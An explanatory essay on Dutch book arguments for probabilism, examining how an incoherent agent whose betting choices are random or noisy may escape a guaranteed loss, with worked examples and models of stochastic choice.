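# Dutch book arguments when the agent's choices are noisy

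## What does the Dutch book argument claim, and where does it assume fixed responses?

The Dutch book argument, used in epistemology and decision theory, aims to show that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, a view philosophers call probabilism. If someone's degrees of belief break these laws, there is a set of bets that each look attractive to her given those beliefs but together lose her money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book, "book" being a bookmaker's word for a set of bets.

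Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at the idea independently. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in Cambridge in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti began publishing on the subject in Italy in 1930, and in *La prévision* (1937) he made the argument a foundation for the theory of personal probability. He seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937, according to *The subjective theory*, a book chapter on the history and mathematics of the idea. Ramsey had mentioned the possibility of a losing book only in passing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, that brevity led to a long debate about what he meant to show.

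The Dutch book argument is usually presented with an agent (the person whose beliefs are in question) who takes every bet that her degrees of belief favour. But a person offered the same bet twice may take it once and refuse it once without changing her mind. The usual presentation doesn't make clear how much of the argument depends on consistent choices, so we have to examine each step.

### Credences, tickets and prices

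A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *ticket on H* is a bet that pays its holder 1 dollar if the proposition H is true and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected payoff for an agent is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her credence in H is x, the expected payoff is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x dollars, so the ticket is worth x dollars to her. She expects to gain if she buys it for less than x dollars or sells it for more, and she is indifferent at a price of exactly x dollars.

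All of this treats money as the measure of value, which requires that each extra dollar matter to the agent as much as the last and that nothing besides the dollars matter at all. Neither is true of real people. A man with just enough for his bus fare has good reason to turn down a bet that a richer man would take, and Ramsey noticed that very small stakes distort choices in a different way, because people are reluctant to bother about trifles. *The subjective theory* recommends stakes small enough to do no damage and large enough to make the bettor think. The other remedy is to state the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the agent wants each outcome. Hájek points out that the standard way of defining utility relies on a theorem that already delivers probabilism, so the Dutch book argument would add little. In what follows, money is the measure of value. Given that, and assuming that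 placing one bet does not affect another, a bundle of tickets is worth the sum of what the individual tickets are worth.

The laws of probability follow from three axioms. No proposition has a negative probability. A tautology, such as "H or not-H", has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, which is called additivity. Credences or prices that satisfy the axioms are *coherent*, and any others are incoherent.

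Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in H and also 0.6 in not-H. (The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same pair of credences in an exercise.) Her opponent is the *bookie*, an imagined figure who knows her credences but knows no more about the world than she does. He offers her a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H for 0.55 each. She values each ticket at 0.60, so she buys both. A *world* is a complete way the facts at stake could turn out, and here there are two.

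| World | Ticket on H pays | Ticket on not-H pays | She paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| H is false | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |

She expects the purchases to leave her 0.10 better off, but they leave her 0.10 worse off in both worlds. The bookie needed neither luck nor inside knowledge. Buying a ticket on not-H for 0.55 changes her wealth in each world exactly as selling a ticket on H for 0.45 would, so in effect she has bought a ticket on H at 0.55 and sold it back at 0.45.

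The bookie charges 0.55 per ticket rather than 0.60 because the agent is indifferent at 0.60, so her credences don't determine whether she buys. If she did buy both tickets at 0.60, she would lose 0.20 instead of 0.10. At any common price above 0.50 and below 0.60, she has a positive reason to buy each ticket and still loses money overall if she buys both.

The formula above gives the case where H is false a weight of 1 − x, which is 0.4 for this agent, although her credence in not-H is 0.6. If she used her actual credences to value buying the ticket on H at 0.55, she would compute 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.55 = −0.06 and refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with pointing out that the standard rule for valuing bets assumes that credences in H and not-H sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to establish. The example still works if she first decides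 what a ticket is worth to her and then compares that value with the price. Most presentations do this, and the example here will too, but the link from credence to price is already a substantive assumption before any question of irregular behaviour arises.

### The theorem and its converse

The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 illustrates the Dutch book theorem. If an agent's prices for tickets violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money in every world.

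The proof takes the axioms one at a time, and additivity is the interesting case. Let H₁ and H₂ be propositions that cannot both be true. Let her prices be p for a ticket on H₁, q for a ticket on H₂ and r for a ticket on "H₁ or H₂". Suppose r is less than p + q. The bookie sells her the tickets on H₁ and H₂ and buys from her the ticket on "H₁ or H₂", so she pays p + q and receives r. If either H₁ or H₂ is true, she collects 1 dollar on the corresponding ticket and owes 1 dollar on the ticket she sold. If neither is true, no more money changes hands. She therefore loses p + q − r in every world. If instead r is greater than p + q, the bookie reverses each transaction and she loses r − p − q. With the textbook's prices of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, she loses 0.10 dollars.

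An agent who violates either of the other two axioms can be guaranteed to lose money with a single bet. If she prices a tautology below $1, she will sell a ticket on it for that price and then have to pay out $1. If she prices it above $1, she will buy the ticket for more than it pays. If she gives any ticket a negative price, she will pay someone to take it and may later have to pay out on it as well.

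The agent who prices tickets on H and on not-H at 0.6 each must violate one of the probability axioms. If she prices the ticket on "H or not-H" at 1, she violates additivity, and if she prices it at 1.2, she overvalues a tautology. The bookie can leave out this third ticket, since a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar is as good as a dollar.

On its own, the theorem gives no one a reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might be open to such losses too. Hájek compares this to mortality. People who violate some rule will eventually die, but so will people who follow it, so the violators' deaths are no argument for the rule. The argument therefore needs the converse Dutch book theorem: if an agent's prices satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses her money in every world. Ramsey asserted something similar, but no proof of his is on record. John Kemeny, in *Fair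 bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), proved it independently, and Lehman credited de Finetti with the substance of the first of his theorems.

The textbook outlines a short proof. Suppose that the agent is coherent and takes only bets whose expected payoff, after subtracting the price, is zero or more. The expected payoff of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected payoffs, so it is also zero or more. A coherent agent's expected payoff is a weighted average over worlds, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. If the bets together lost money in every world, this average would be negative, so there must be at least one world in which she does not lose. For instance, an agent with credences 0.6 in H and 0.4 in not-H buys the first of the bookie's tickets at 0.55 and refuses the second, which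 is worth only 0.40 to her. She loses 0.55 if H is false but gains 0.45 if H is true.

The restriction to finitely many bets matters because an agent who satisfies all three axioms can still face an infinite set of bets that loses in every world. The later examples need only a few bets each.

### From the theorem to a demand on belief

Neither theorem mentions rationality. The argument that philosophers build on them has roughly this shape:

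1. An agent's credences fix which bets are acceptable to her.
2. If her credences are incoherent, some set of bets, each acceptable to her, loses money in every world.
3. It is a defect in an agent to be exposed to such a set.
4. So credences should be coherent.

These lines don't mention the bookie, and Hájek argues that his cunning is dispensable. A bumbling or kindly bookie could accidentally sell her the pair of tickets that guarantees a loss. Extra knowledge would not help him either. If he knew that H was false, he could take her money in the actual world by selling her tickets on H, but he would have had to pay out if H had been true, and the argument requires a loss in either case. He must therefore exploit something in her credences, which she could in principle find by reasoning alone.

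Much of the criticism concerns the step from exposure to defect. One objection, which Hájek has pressed under the name "Czech book", is that incoherent credences also allow sure gains. If the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 regards 0.60 as a fair price for buying and for selling, a generous bookie could buy both tickets from her at that price. She would take in 1.20, pay out 1.00, and gain 0.20 in every world. The objection is that the possible loss should not count against her credences if the possible gain does not count for them. Hájek's own reply is to let the agent also accept bets that are better than fair. A coherent agent with credence 0.5 in each proposition would then gladly sell both tickets at 0.60. Sure gains are therefore open to everyone, but sure losses only to the incoherent, which is the asymmetry the argument needs.

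### Judging a bet acceptable and accepting it

The weakness that matters for noisy agents is earlier in the argument, in the word "acceptable". Calling a bet at 0.55 acceptable to an agent may mean that she judges it worth taking, or that she will take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some presentations move from the first meaning to the second, claiming that the agent will actually accept the bets that match her credences, to tighten the connection between incoherence and loss.

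Weatherson's reconstruction of the practical form of the argument, in the draft *Dutch Books and Infinity* (2005), includes the stronger claim that an agent who values a ticket above its price is certain to buy it. In the example that opens Skyrms's *Coherence*, a bookmaker with incoherent prices "will buy or sell these contracts in any quantity" at his fair price or better, and a customer can keep taking gold from him for as long as she likes. Other presentations build the fixed response into the rules of the game. In *The subjective theory*, Mr B names a number q for an event, and then Ms A chooses the stake, which may be positive (he bets on the event) or negative (he bets against it). Every bet at that rate then goes through without any further decision by Mr B. His only free response is naming q, and the set-up assumes that q measures his belief.

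Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in both H and not-H meets the bookie and, for no particular reason, buys the ticket on H but not the ticket on not-H. If the premise concerns her judgement, it still holds. She values both tickets above their price, and the pair would lose 0.10 whether or not H is true, even if she had bought neither. If the premise concerns what she will do, it is false, and she no longer faces a sure loss. She holds one ticket that cost 0.55, and she gains 0.45 if H is true. The loss follows only if she always buys both tickets, so this version of the argument assumes fixed responses. The judgement version assumes only that her valuations stay fixed.

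The converse theorem also assumes fixed responses. Its proof covers an agent who takes *only* bets with an expected payoff of zero or more. If the theorem is read as a prediction about behaviour, it requires her to turn down every bad bet as reliably as the Dutch book theorem requires her to take every good one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "sure loss" in the theorem has to mean a loss if the parties actually place and settle the bets. That condition matters a great deal when the agent's responses vary, so it is better to include it in the definition. A *sure loss* is then a net loss in every world and for every possible outcome of the agent's random responses. The requirement about responses adds nothing when they are fixed, which may be why hardly anyone states it.

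What the textbook calls the betting interpretation would close the gap between judging and accepting by defining credence in terms of betting. On this view, having credence 0.6 in H just means being willing to buy a ticket on H for up to 0.60 and to sell one for 0.60 or more. An agent who sometimes buys at 0.55 and sometimes refuses would then have no definite credence, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a premise. The textbook rejects the interpretation on other grounds, partly because real people do not value bets by their expected payoff in money. It instead applies the argument to an imaginary counterpart who has exactly the agent's beliefs, wants only money, and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If the agent's beliefs are rational, so are the counterpart's, because what a person wants and how she chooses have no bearing on whether her beliefs are reasonable.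 The counterpart's responses are fixed by stipulation, so irregularity in the real agent's choices does not undermine the argument, provided that there is a fact about which credences the two of them share.

A defender who takes the argument to be about judgement can't rely on the threat of actual loss and has to identify another defect. Ramsey suggests one when he writes that the choices of someone who violated the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". An agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation values a pair of one-dollar tickets, one on each, at $1.20, even though the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. Skyrms takes this inconsistency to be the real content of the argument and the cunning bettor to be a dramatic device. David Christensen goes further and asks only which bets an agent's credences sanction as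 fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a version along Ramsey's lines reveals a defect in how an agent evaluates her options, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide evaluation. It is more cautious about whether the defect always amounts to irrationality, since someone may be incoherent only because she has failed to recognise a difficult logical truth.

### Refusing bets for a reason

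Writers on Dutch books already know that an agent may fail to take a bet she judges favourable. She may see the bookie coming and turn him down, suspect a trick (Weatherson quotes Damon Runyon's warning about such bets), need the money for her fare, or dislike gambling. An agent can similarly escape the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a small fee for each trade up and ends up with her original item and less money. As *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, an agent who foresees the whole series of trades can block the standard version by declining one of them. In all these cases she refuses because of something she knows or wants, so a defender of the argument can stipulate that she cares only about money, that the stakes are modest and that she suspects nothing. These stipulations don't remove noise. Even without foresight, strategy or distaste for betting,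 an agent with noisy responses can think both tickets cheap, have the money for both and fully intend to buy them, and still have some chance of ending up with only one.

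## What does it mean for an agent's responses to be noisy?

An agent's responses are noisy if she may take a bet on one occasion and refuse it at the same price on another, even though she has learned nothing new and has no other reason to change her answer. The probability of each answer stays the same. The *acceptance probability* is the chance that she takes a given bet at a given price, and her *disposition* is the stable tendency that fixes this chance. Even a bookie who knows her disposition completely can't tell whether she will take the next bet he offers.

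### The acceptance curve

Suppose the bookie offers a ticket on H at many different prices, and we plot the chance that the agent buys against the price. If she has fixed responses and values the ticket at 0.60, the graph is a step, because she always buys below 0.60 and never buys above it. If her responses are noisy, the graph is usually a falling S-shaped curve, close to 1 for very cheap tickets, close to 0 for very expensive ones, and steepest in between.

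The classic evidence for this shape comes from an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *Noise in Cognition*, a 2024 review of how people's answers vary. Participants saw a hand of poker dice and could either try to beat it, for a stated gain or loss, or decline and keep what they had. The same person would sometimes accept and sometimes decline the same game, and was least consistent when playing and declining had nearly the same expected value.

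A convenient formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

P(she buys at price x) = 1 / (1 + exp((x − c)/t))

Here c is the *switching price*, at which she is equally likely to buy or refuse, and t is the amount of noise, measured in dollars. With c = 0.60 and t = 0.05, she buys with probability 0.95 at a price of 0.45, 0.73 at 0.55, 0.27 at 0.65 and 0.05 at 0.75. Each time the price rises by t, the odds that she buys are divided by about 2.7. If t is only 0.01, she buys at 0.55 with probability above 0.99, and the curve is nearly the fixed agent's step. If t is 0.20, that probability is only 0.56. If the bookie offers to buy a ticket from her instead, a higher price makes her more likely to agree, so the curve slopes upward.

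The formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. At a price of 1.05, which is more than the ticket can pay, the agent with t = 0.05 still has about one chance in 8,000 of buying it. A person's t also doesn't have to be constant. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, reports a study by Hey in which a model that let the noise depend on how long people took to answer did significantly better than a model with constant noise for 36 of 80 subjects.

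### Tremble, random error and random credence

An acceptance curve shows how often an agent buys, but not why she sometimes doesn't. Economists have long worried about this. The article *Probabilising the consumer* credits Georgescu-Roegen with defining a probabilistic notion of preference in 1936. Three models now dominate the literature, and they differ in whether refusing a cheap ticket counts as a mistake.

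In the *tremble* model, the agent has a fixed credence and a fixed value for the ticket. Each time the bookie makes an offer, with probability φ she ignores that value and picks an option at random, as if by a lapse of attention. Otherwise she does what her valuation recommends. A random pick is right half the time, so she buys with probability 1 − φ/2 when the ticket costs less than her value for it, and with probability φ/2 when it costs more. She makes a mistake only when a lapse leads her to pick the worse option, and how much the mistake costs her does not affect how often it happens. Monroe traces this model to Harless and Camerer, who proposed it in 1994.

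The *random error* model also gives her a fixed valuation, but an error disturbs her comparison of value and price. The model adds an error ε, which averages zero, to her surplus from buying, c − x, and she buys if c − x + ε is positive. The chance that she buys is therefore the chance that ε exceeds x − c. If ε follows a logistic distribution with scale t, that chance is exactly the formula above, and the switching price is her true value for the ticket. Sanborn and colleagues note that, in choices between two options, normally distributed errors give a curve that is hard to distinguish from the logistic one.

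The same formula follows from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 rule that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. Let the strength of an option be exp(value/t). Buying has value c − x and refusing has value 0, so she buys with probability exp((c − x)/t) / (exp((c − x)/t) + 1), which rearranges into the logistic curve. On the random error model, she makes a mistake if she refuses to pay 0.55 for a ticket that is worth 0.60 to her, and such mistakes become rarer as they cost her more. The agent with t = 0.05 refuses a ticket with an expected gain of five cents 27 per cent of the time, and one with an expected gain of fifteen cents only 5 per cent of the time.

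Monroe defines a choice error as choosing an option that gives the agent less utility than another available option. An observer can therefore call a choice an error only relative to some account of what the agent really values. Trembles and random errors both presuppose such an account, while the third model does not assign the agent one single valuation.

In the *random credence* model, the agent has a set of credence functions, each with a probability. She draws one at random and acts on it without error. The model is adapted from a model of preferences. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) proposed an early form of that model in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*, and Loomes and Sugden generalised it in 1995. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, as Braga summarises it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each person has a set of preference orderings and makes each decision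 according to one drawn at random. For bets on H, the relevant variation is in belief, so the agent draws a credence instead of a preference.

Each time she chooses, the agent draws her credence in H from a fixed set with fixed probabilities. She buys a bet on H at price x whenever the credence she has drawn is above x. If that credence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70, she buys at 0.55 three times out of four, always buys below 0.50 and never buys above 0.70. When she refuses at 0.55, she may have drawn a credence of 0.52, and refusing is not a mistake given that credence. A critic who calls it a mistake would have to argue that she should have used some other credence, perhaps the average of the set.

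The table below compares the three models for an agent whose switching price is 0.60. The tremble probability is 0.20, the random error is t = 0.05, and the random credences are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.70.

| Price of ticket on H | Tremble | Random error | Random credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
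| 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In this example, random error and random credence are almost indistinguishable near the switching price, but they lead to different choices when one option is plainly worse than the other. The trembling agent buys a one-dollar ticket at $1.05 as often as at $0.65, whereas the agent with random credences never pays more than a dollar, because no credence is above 1.

Experiments on gambles give a rough idea of which pattern is closer to the truth. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10 dominates a 10 per cent chance of £30 and a 15 per cent chance of £10. According to Sanborn and colleagues, people offered the same pair of gambles twice reverse their choice about 25 per cent of the time when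 the expected values are similar, but when one gamble dominates, the rate was 2.39 per cent in one experiment and 5.48 per cent in another. A constant rate of trembling can't produce both the high rate and the low ones. According to an analysis by Loomes and Sugden, random error predicts too many dominated choices. Pure random preference predicts none, so even one in the data refutes it.

A natural response is to combine the models. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden found in 2002 that random preferences with an added tremble fitted their data best, and that the trembles became less frequent as people answered more questions. Monroe adds that this model's advantage over random error was no longer clear without the pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. People in these experiments were told all the probabilities, so what varied was presumably how they valued money and risk. The results make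 the random preference model a serious candidate, but they don't show that anyone draws credences at random.

### One draw or several

The random credence model must specify how long a draw lasts. The agent may use one credence function for a whole set of bets (a *single draw*) or draw again for each bet (*fresh draws*).

Suppose an agent has two credence functions and draws each with probability one half. One assigns a credence of 0.7 to H and 0.3 to not-H, and the other reverses these numbers. The bookie offers her a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H at 0.55 each.

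| What she buys | Probability with a single draw | Probability with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ticket on H | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only the ticket on not-H | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both tickets | 0 | 1/4 |
| Neither ticket | 0 | 1/4 |

In both cases she buys each ticket half the time, so the cases differ only in which tickets she buys together. A Dutch book depends on which bets an agent holds together. Her acceptance curves give only the probability that she buys each ticket separately, so they aren't enough to determine whether she can lose money for certain.

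In the usual form of random preference theory, a person's preferences are drawn once for each decision. Monroe also describes a rarer version in which they are drawn anew for each option within a decision, so a person may judge one gamble cautiously and another boldly. Someone who does this can choose a dominated gamble, which the usual form rules out. If the bookie offers both tickets at once, the agent may treat them as one decision or as two, so it is not obvious which version fits his offer.

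Real variation probably lies somewhere between the two extremes. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues discuss, participants tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times in a row, without feedback. Estimates close together in the series tended to resemble each other, and this dependence lasted over long runs of trials. If credences drift in the same way, an agent will judge two tickets offered in the same minute by nearly the same credence, but may judge two offered a month apart by quite different ones. Sanborn and colleagues note that most of this evidence concerns estimates rather than choices between two options.

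### Sampling as a source of noise

The sampling hypothesis, which Icard defends in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, describes one mechanism that could make a mind produce random credences. On this view, people have an internal model that generates possible situations, some more often than others. The probability they give to an event is the model's tendency to produce it, not a number stored for each proposition. Icard's example is a small artificial network that generates imaginary rooms. When the rooms must include a sink, 56 per cent of them also have a stove, although no part of the network contains the figure 0.56.

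To answer a question, the person runs the model a few times and gives the most common answer, breaking ties at random. Suppose her model generates event A with probability 0.7 and event B with probability 0.3, and someone asks her which will happen.

With one sample, she answers A whenever the sample is A, which is 70 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*, because the frequency of an answer matches the probability of the event. Two samples give the same result. Both are A with probability 0.49. They disagree with probability 0.42, and she then picks A half the time, so she answers A with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. With three samples, the chance of a majority for A is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78. It rises to 0.92 with 11 samples and 0.98 with 25. An agent who drew enough samples would give the same answer practically every time.

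A bet also has a price, so a majority vote is too crude. Icard has a second rule, on which the person adds up what each action would earn over the sampled situations and takes the action with the highest total. If H is true in k of her R samples, buying a ticket on H at price x would have earned k dollars and cost Rx in total, so she buys when k/R is greater than x. She acts as though her credence were k/R, which varies from one set of samples to the next, so sampling is a mechanism for random credence. She makes a single draw if she reuses the same samples for several bets, and fresh draws if she samples again for each bet.

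The number of samples changes the shape of her acceptance curve. Suppose the model generates H with probability 0.6. With one sample, she buys 60 per cent of the time at any price between 0 and 1 dollar, so the curve is flat and has no switching price. With ten samples, she buys at 0.55 with probability 0.63 and at 0.95 with probability 0.006, so the curve now falls as the price rises. With a hundred samples, she buys at 0.55 with probability 0.82, and with a thousand she almost always buys at that price.

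Luce's rule can reproduce this progression from matching to near-certainty if its noise parameter shrinks. Icard prefers sampling as an explanation because an agent who followed Luce's rule would first have to compute her probabilities exactly, and it would be puzzling if she didn't then just act on them. He also cites an analysis by Vul and colleagues of several decades of matching experiments, in which people behaved as if they drew more samples when the stakes were higher. If that is right, an agent has some control over how noisy her responses are.

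Icard acknowledges that the hypothesis has limits. An adult who is told that a die has five red faces and one green face, and is asked which colour will come up next, will say red every time. A person who relied on one sample would say green one time in six. A person who went with the majority of three samples would say green with probability 16/216, or about one in 14. Icard gives this rate as one in 54, which understates the mismatch with actual behaviour. People evidently answer some questions by another method. A match between a group's answers and the probabilities also does not establish that any individual is noisy, because 70 per cent of the population might always answer A and the rest always B. Testing for noise in an individual requires asking the same person the same question at least twice.

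### Asking the same person twice

People who are asked the same question twice can remember their first answer, so experimenters in the 1950s and 1960s placed many other questions between the two occasions. In the studies that Luce and Suppes reviewed in 1965, people gave inconsistent answers to the repeated question and, on Icard's account of the review, did not realize they had.

*Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler 2008) tested whether two guesses from the same person contain more information than one. Researchers already knew that the average guess of a crowd tends to be more accurate than its members' guesses. Vul and Pashler looked for the same effect within individuals, using factual questions with numerical answers. As Icard reports the results, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the guesses taken singly, and the improvement was greater when the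 guesses were three weeks apart than when they were made on the same day. If people had merely repeated one fixed estimate, averaging would have gained nothing. The gain suggests that the guesses had partly independent errors, and that the errors became more independent as memory of the first guess faded. People may also learn something relevant in three weeks, but that can't explain the smaller gain on a single day.

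The studies closest to the subject of credence ask people for probabilities directly. Sundh and colleagues had people repeatedly estimate probabilities such as the chance of rain on a random day in England. Their answers varied although they had received no new information, and according to Sanborn and colleagues they varied most for probabilities near one half and least near 0 and 1. Sampling predicts this pattern, because the proportion of successes in R samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/R), which for ten samples is 0.16 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Noise of constant size added to a fixed credence would not produce the same peak in the middle, even with answers limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is some of the best evidence that the opinion itself can vary, and not just its expression, though a stated estimate is still a response, and other accounts of how people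 produce estimates might fit the same pattern.

Orderly changes in a person seem to explain only some of the differences between their repeated answers. In experiments with gambles, people tend to become more cautious as the session goes on, which accounts for part of the 25 per cent reversal rate, but more than 14 per cent of repeated answers were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for this drift. Spicer and colleagues (2024) presented the choices in the same order each time, to control for the influence of the preceding question, and found substantial inconsistency even between the eleventh and twelfth repetitions, when there should have been little left to learn. Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) used a task in which people combined several visual cues to decide between categories. They showed exactly the same trials more than once, which let them separate consistent errors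 of reasoning from random ones, and they attributed two-thirds of the noise in behaviour to randomness in the inference.

### Changed evidence, deliberate mixing and indifference

An agent who buys a ticket on rain at 0.55 in the morning and refuses it in the afternoon may have changed her credence because she looked at the sky. The basic Dutch book argument does not apply to bets separated by a change of evidence, because it concerns bets that are acceptable to her at one time. Noise can lead her to accept one offer and refuse an identical one even when all the offers come at once and she has learned nothing.

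She might also vary her answers on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who choose at random because they prefer a mixture of two options to either one alone, much as an investor prefers to hold two shares rather than one. The paper cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people were knowingly asked the same question three times in a row and still gave different answers. Most of them later said they had done so deliberately. In Germany, university applicants had to submit several rankings of the places they wanted, and a random draw decided which ranking counted. Dwenger and colleagues found that a significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even where they had no strategic reason to.

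Earlier evidence had gone against deliberate mixing. In 1995, Hey and Carbone tested a model of it and could fit the model to only 4 of their 45 subjects. It did better than a random error model for 2 of these, with believable estimates for just one. But they tested only one mathematical form, so its failure doesn't rule out deliberate mixing in general. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how a better test might work. If a person wants to mix two options, removing one can make her *less* likely to choose the other, because she can no longer mix them. If her preferences are merely random, removing an option can never have this effect.

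The Dutch book argument usually stipulates that the agent values bets by their expected payoff in money, which already rules out deliberate randomising. If she expects to gain five cents from a ticket and buys it with probability q, her expected gain is 5q cents. This is greatest when q is 1, so by her own estimate randomising on purpose can only lose her money.

Indifference is the remaining case. An agent who values the ticket at 0.60 could toss a coin when the price is exactly 0.60 without making a mistake, which is why the bookie in the original example charged 0.55. An agent who was merely indifferent at 0.60 will always buy at the five-cent discount, but an agent with a random error of t = 0.05 will still refuse more than a quarter of the time.

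## Why does an incoherent agent with noisy responses escape a guaranteed loss?

Suppose the bookie again offers tickets on H and on not-H at 0.55 each to the agent who has credence 0.6 in both. This time she chooses at random whether to buy on one offer in five, so she buys each ticket with probability 0.9. Her lapses are independent of each other and of whether H is true.

| What she buys | Probability | Net result if H is true | Net result if H is false |
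|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets | 0.81 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Only the ticket on H | 0.09 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Only the ticket on not-H | 0.09 | −0.55 | +0.45 |
| Neither ticket | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

She will probably buy both tickets and lose the usual ten cents, but she has a 0.10 chance of avoiding a loss whether or not H is true. Because the two tickets together cost more than a dollar, she loses money exactly when she buys the ticket that turns out to be worthless, which she does nine times in ten. If H is true, for example, she avoids a loss by buying only the ticket on H or buying nothing.

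The bookie is no longer guaranteed a profit either, because he sometimes sells only the winning ticket and pays out 0.45 more than he took in. But noise doesn't make the agent's choices more prudent, since she is just as likely to buy only the losing ticket and lose 0.55, instead of the 0.10 she would lose by buying both.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe an agent with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails on one coin toss. If her responses were fixed, a bookie could sell her a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, each paying 1, for 0.75 apiece and make 0.50 for certain. If her responses are noisy, she will sometimes refuse one ticket or both. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such an agent never faces a sure loss, although she still loses money on average.

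### What the theorem leaves out

*A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) defines a Dutch book as a set of bets B such that B(w) < 0 for every world w, where B(w) is the buyer's net payoff in w. The definition assumes that the buyer holds every bet in B, so it has no symbol for her response.

To describe a noisy agent we need a second variable. Let r be the way her responses fall, for instance "buys the first ticket, refuses the second", and let B(w, r) be her net payoff in world w given r. If r* is the response of accepting everything, the Dutch book theorem says that the bookie can find bets with

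B(w, r*) < 0 for every w.

A sure loss requires more:

B(w, r) < 0 for every w and every r that might occur.

The two statements are equivalent if her responses are fixed, but the second doesn't follow from the first if her responses are noisy. The bookie can choose bets that cover every w, but he doesn't choose r.

Philosophers have examined what makes a loss "guaranteed", though usually with other problems in mind. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* describes a man called Alan who pays £1.10 for two bets that are bound to return exactly £1.00. To test whether his loss is guaranteed, Mahtani varies the rest of the world but keeps Alan's credences fixed, along with his judgment that the bets are fair. If Alan is noisy, his judgment stays fixed in this test but his purchases don't, because the same credences sometimes lead him to buy and sometimes to refuse. Mahtani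 also imagines a bookie who reads Alan's credences from a spreadsheet and designs bets that he knows Alan will accept. Even if the spreadsheet also listed every acceptance probability, the bookie wouldn't know which bets a noisy Alan would end up holding.

Mahtani thinks the usual test counts too many people as incoherent. Charlotte's credence in some claim is 0.75, but she is only 80 per cent sure that this is her credence. A bookie can pay her 0.80 for a promise to hand over 1.00 if her credence is 0.75. With her credences held fixed, she is certain to lose 0.20, yet being unsure of her own credence hardly seems incoherent. Mahtani therefore tests bets against interpretations instead of worlds. A set of bets shows an agent to be incoherent only if it would lose her money whatever the non-logical words in it meant. Charlotte's bet no longer shows her to be incoherent, but the change doesn't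 solve the problem of noise. Alan loses under every interpretation if he holds both of his bets, but if he holds only one, he loses under some interpretations and gains under others.

Noise does not always remove a sure loss. Zollman and Dorst have in mind normally distributed errors and sampling, either of which gives an agent some chance of refusing at any price that matters. But suppose that an agent's credences in H and in not-H each vary only between 0.55 and 0.65. Her answers are as unpredictable as a coin toss at a price of $0.60, but at $0.52 she always buys both tickets and loses $0.04 for certain. To escape, she must have some chance of refusing at least one ticket at every pair of prices that adds up to more than a dollar. Credences that range down to 0.50 are just noisy enough to give her that chance.

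When the book consists of a single bet, a noisy agent can escape the loss only by breaking even. Suppose an agent values a ticket on "H or not-H" at 1.20, and the bookie offers it at 1.10. If she buys it with probability 0.9, she loses 0.10 when she buys and breaks even when she doesn't. This resembles what *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* calls a weak Dutch book, a set of bets that brings a gain in no world and a loss in at least one, except that here her response determines whether she loses or breaks even. A noisy agent can profit only from a book of several bets, because then she may hold one bet without the others that were meant to offset it.

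### Sure, probable, expected and eventual loss

People who say that an incoherent agent "will lose money" may mean that she is sure to lose, or only that she is more likely than not to lose in each world. They may also mean that she has an expected loss in every world, averaging over her responses, or that the probability that she is behind approaches 1 if the bookie keeps offering her bets.

The next table applies these to three agents who face the two tickets at 0.55 and differ only in how often they buy.

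| | Buys each ticket always | Buys each with probability 0.9 | Buys each with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loss sure? | Yes | No | No |
| Chance of a loss in one round, in either world | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Expected loss in one round, in either world | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Chance of being behind after many rounds | 1 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |

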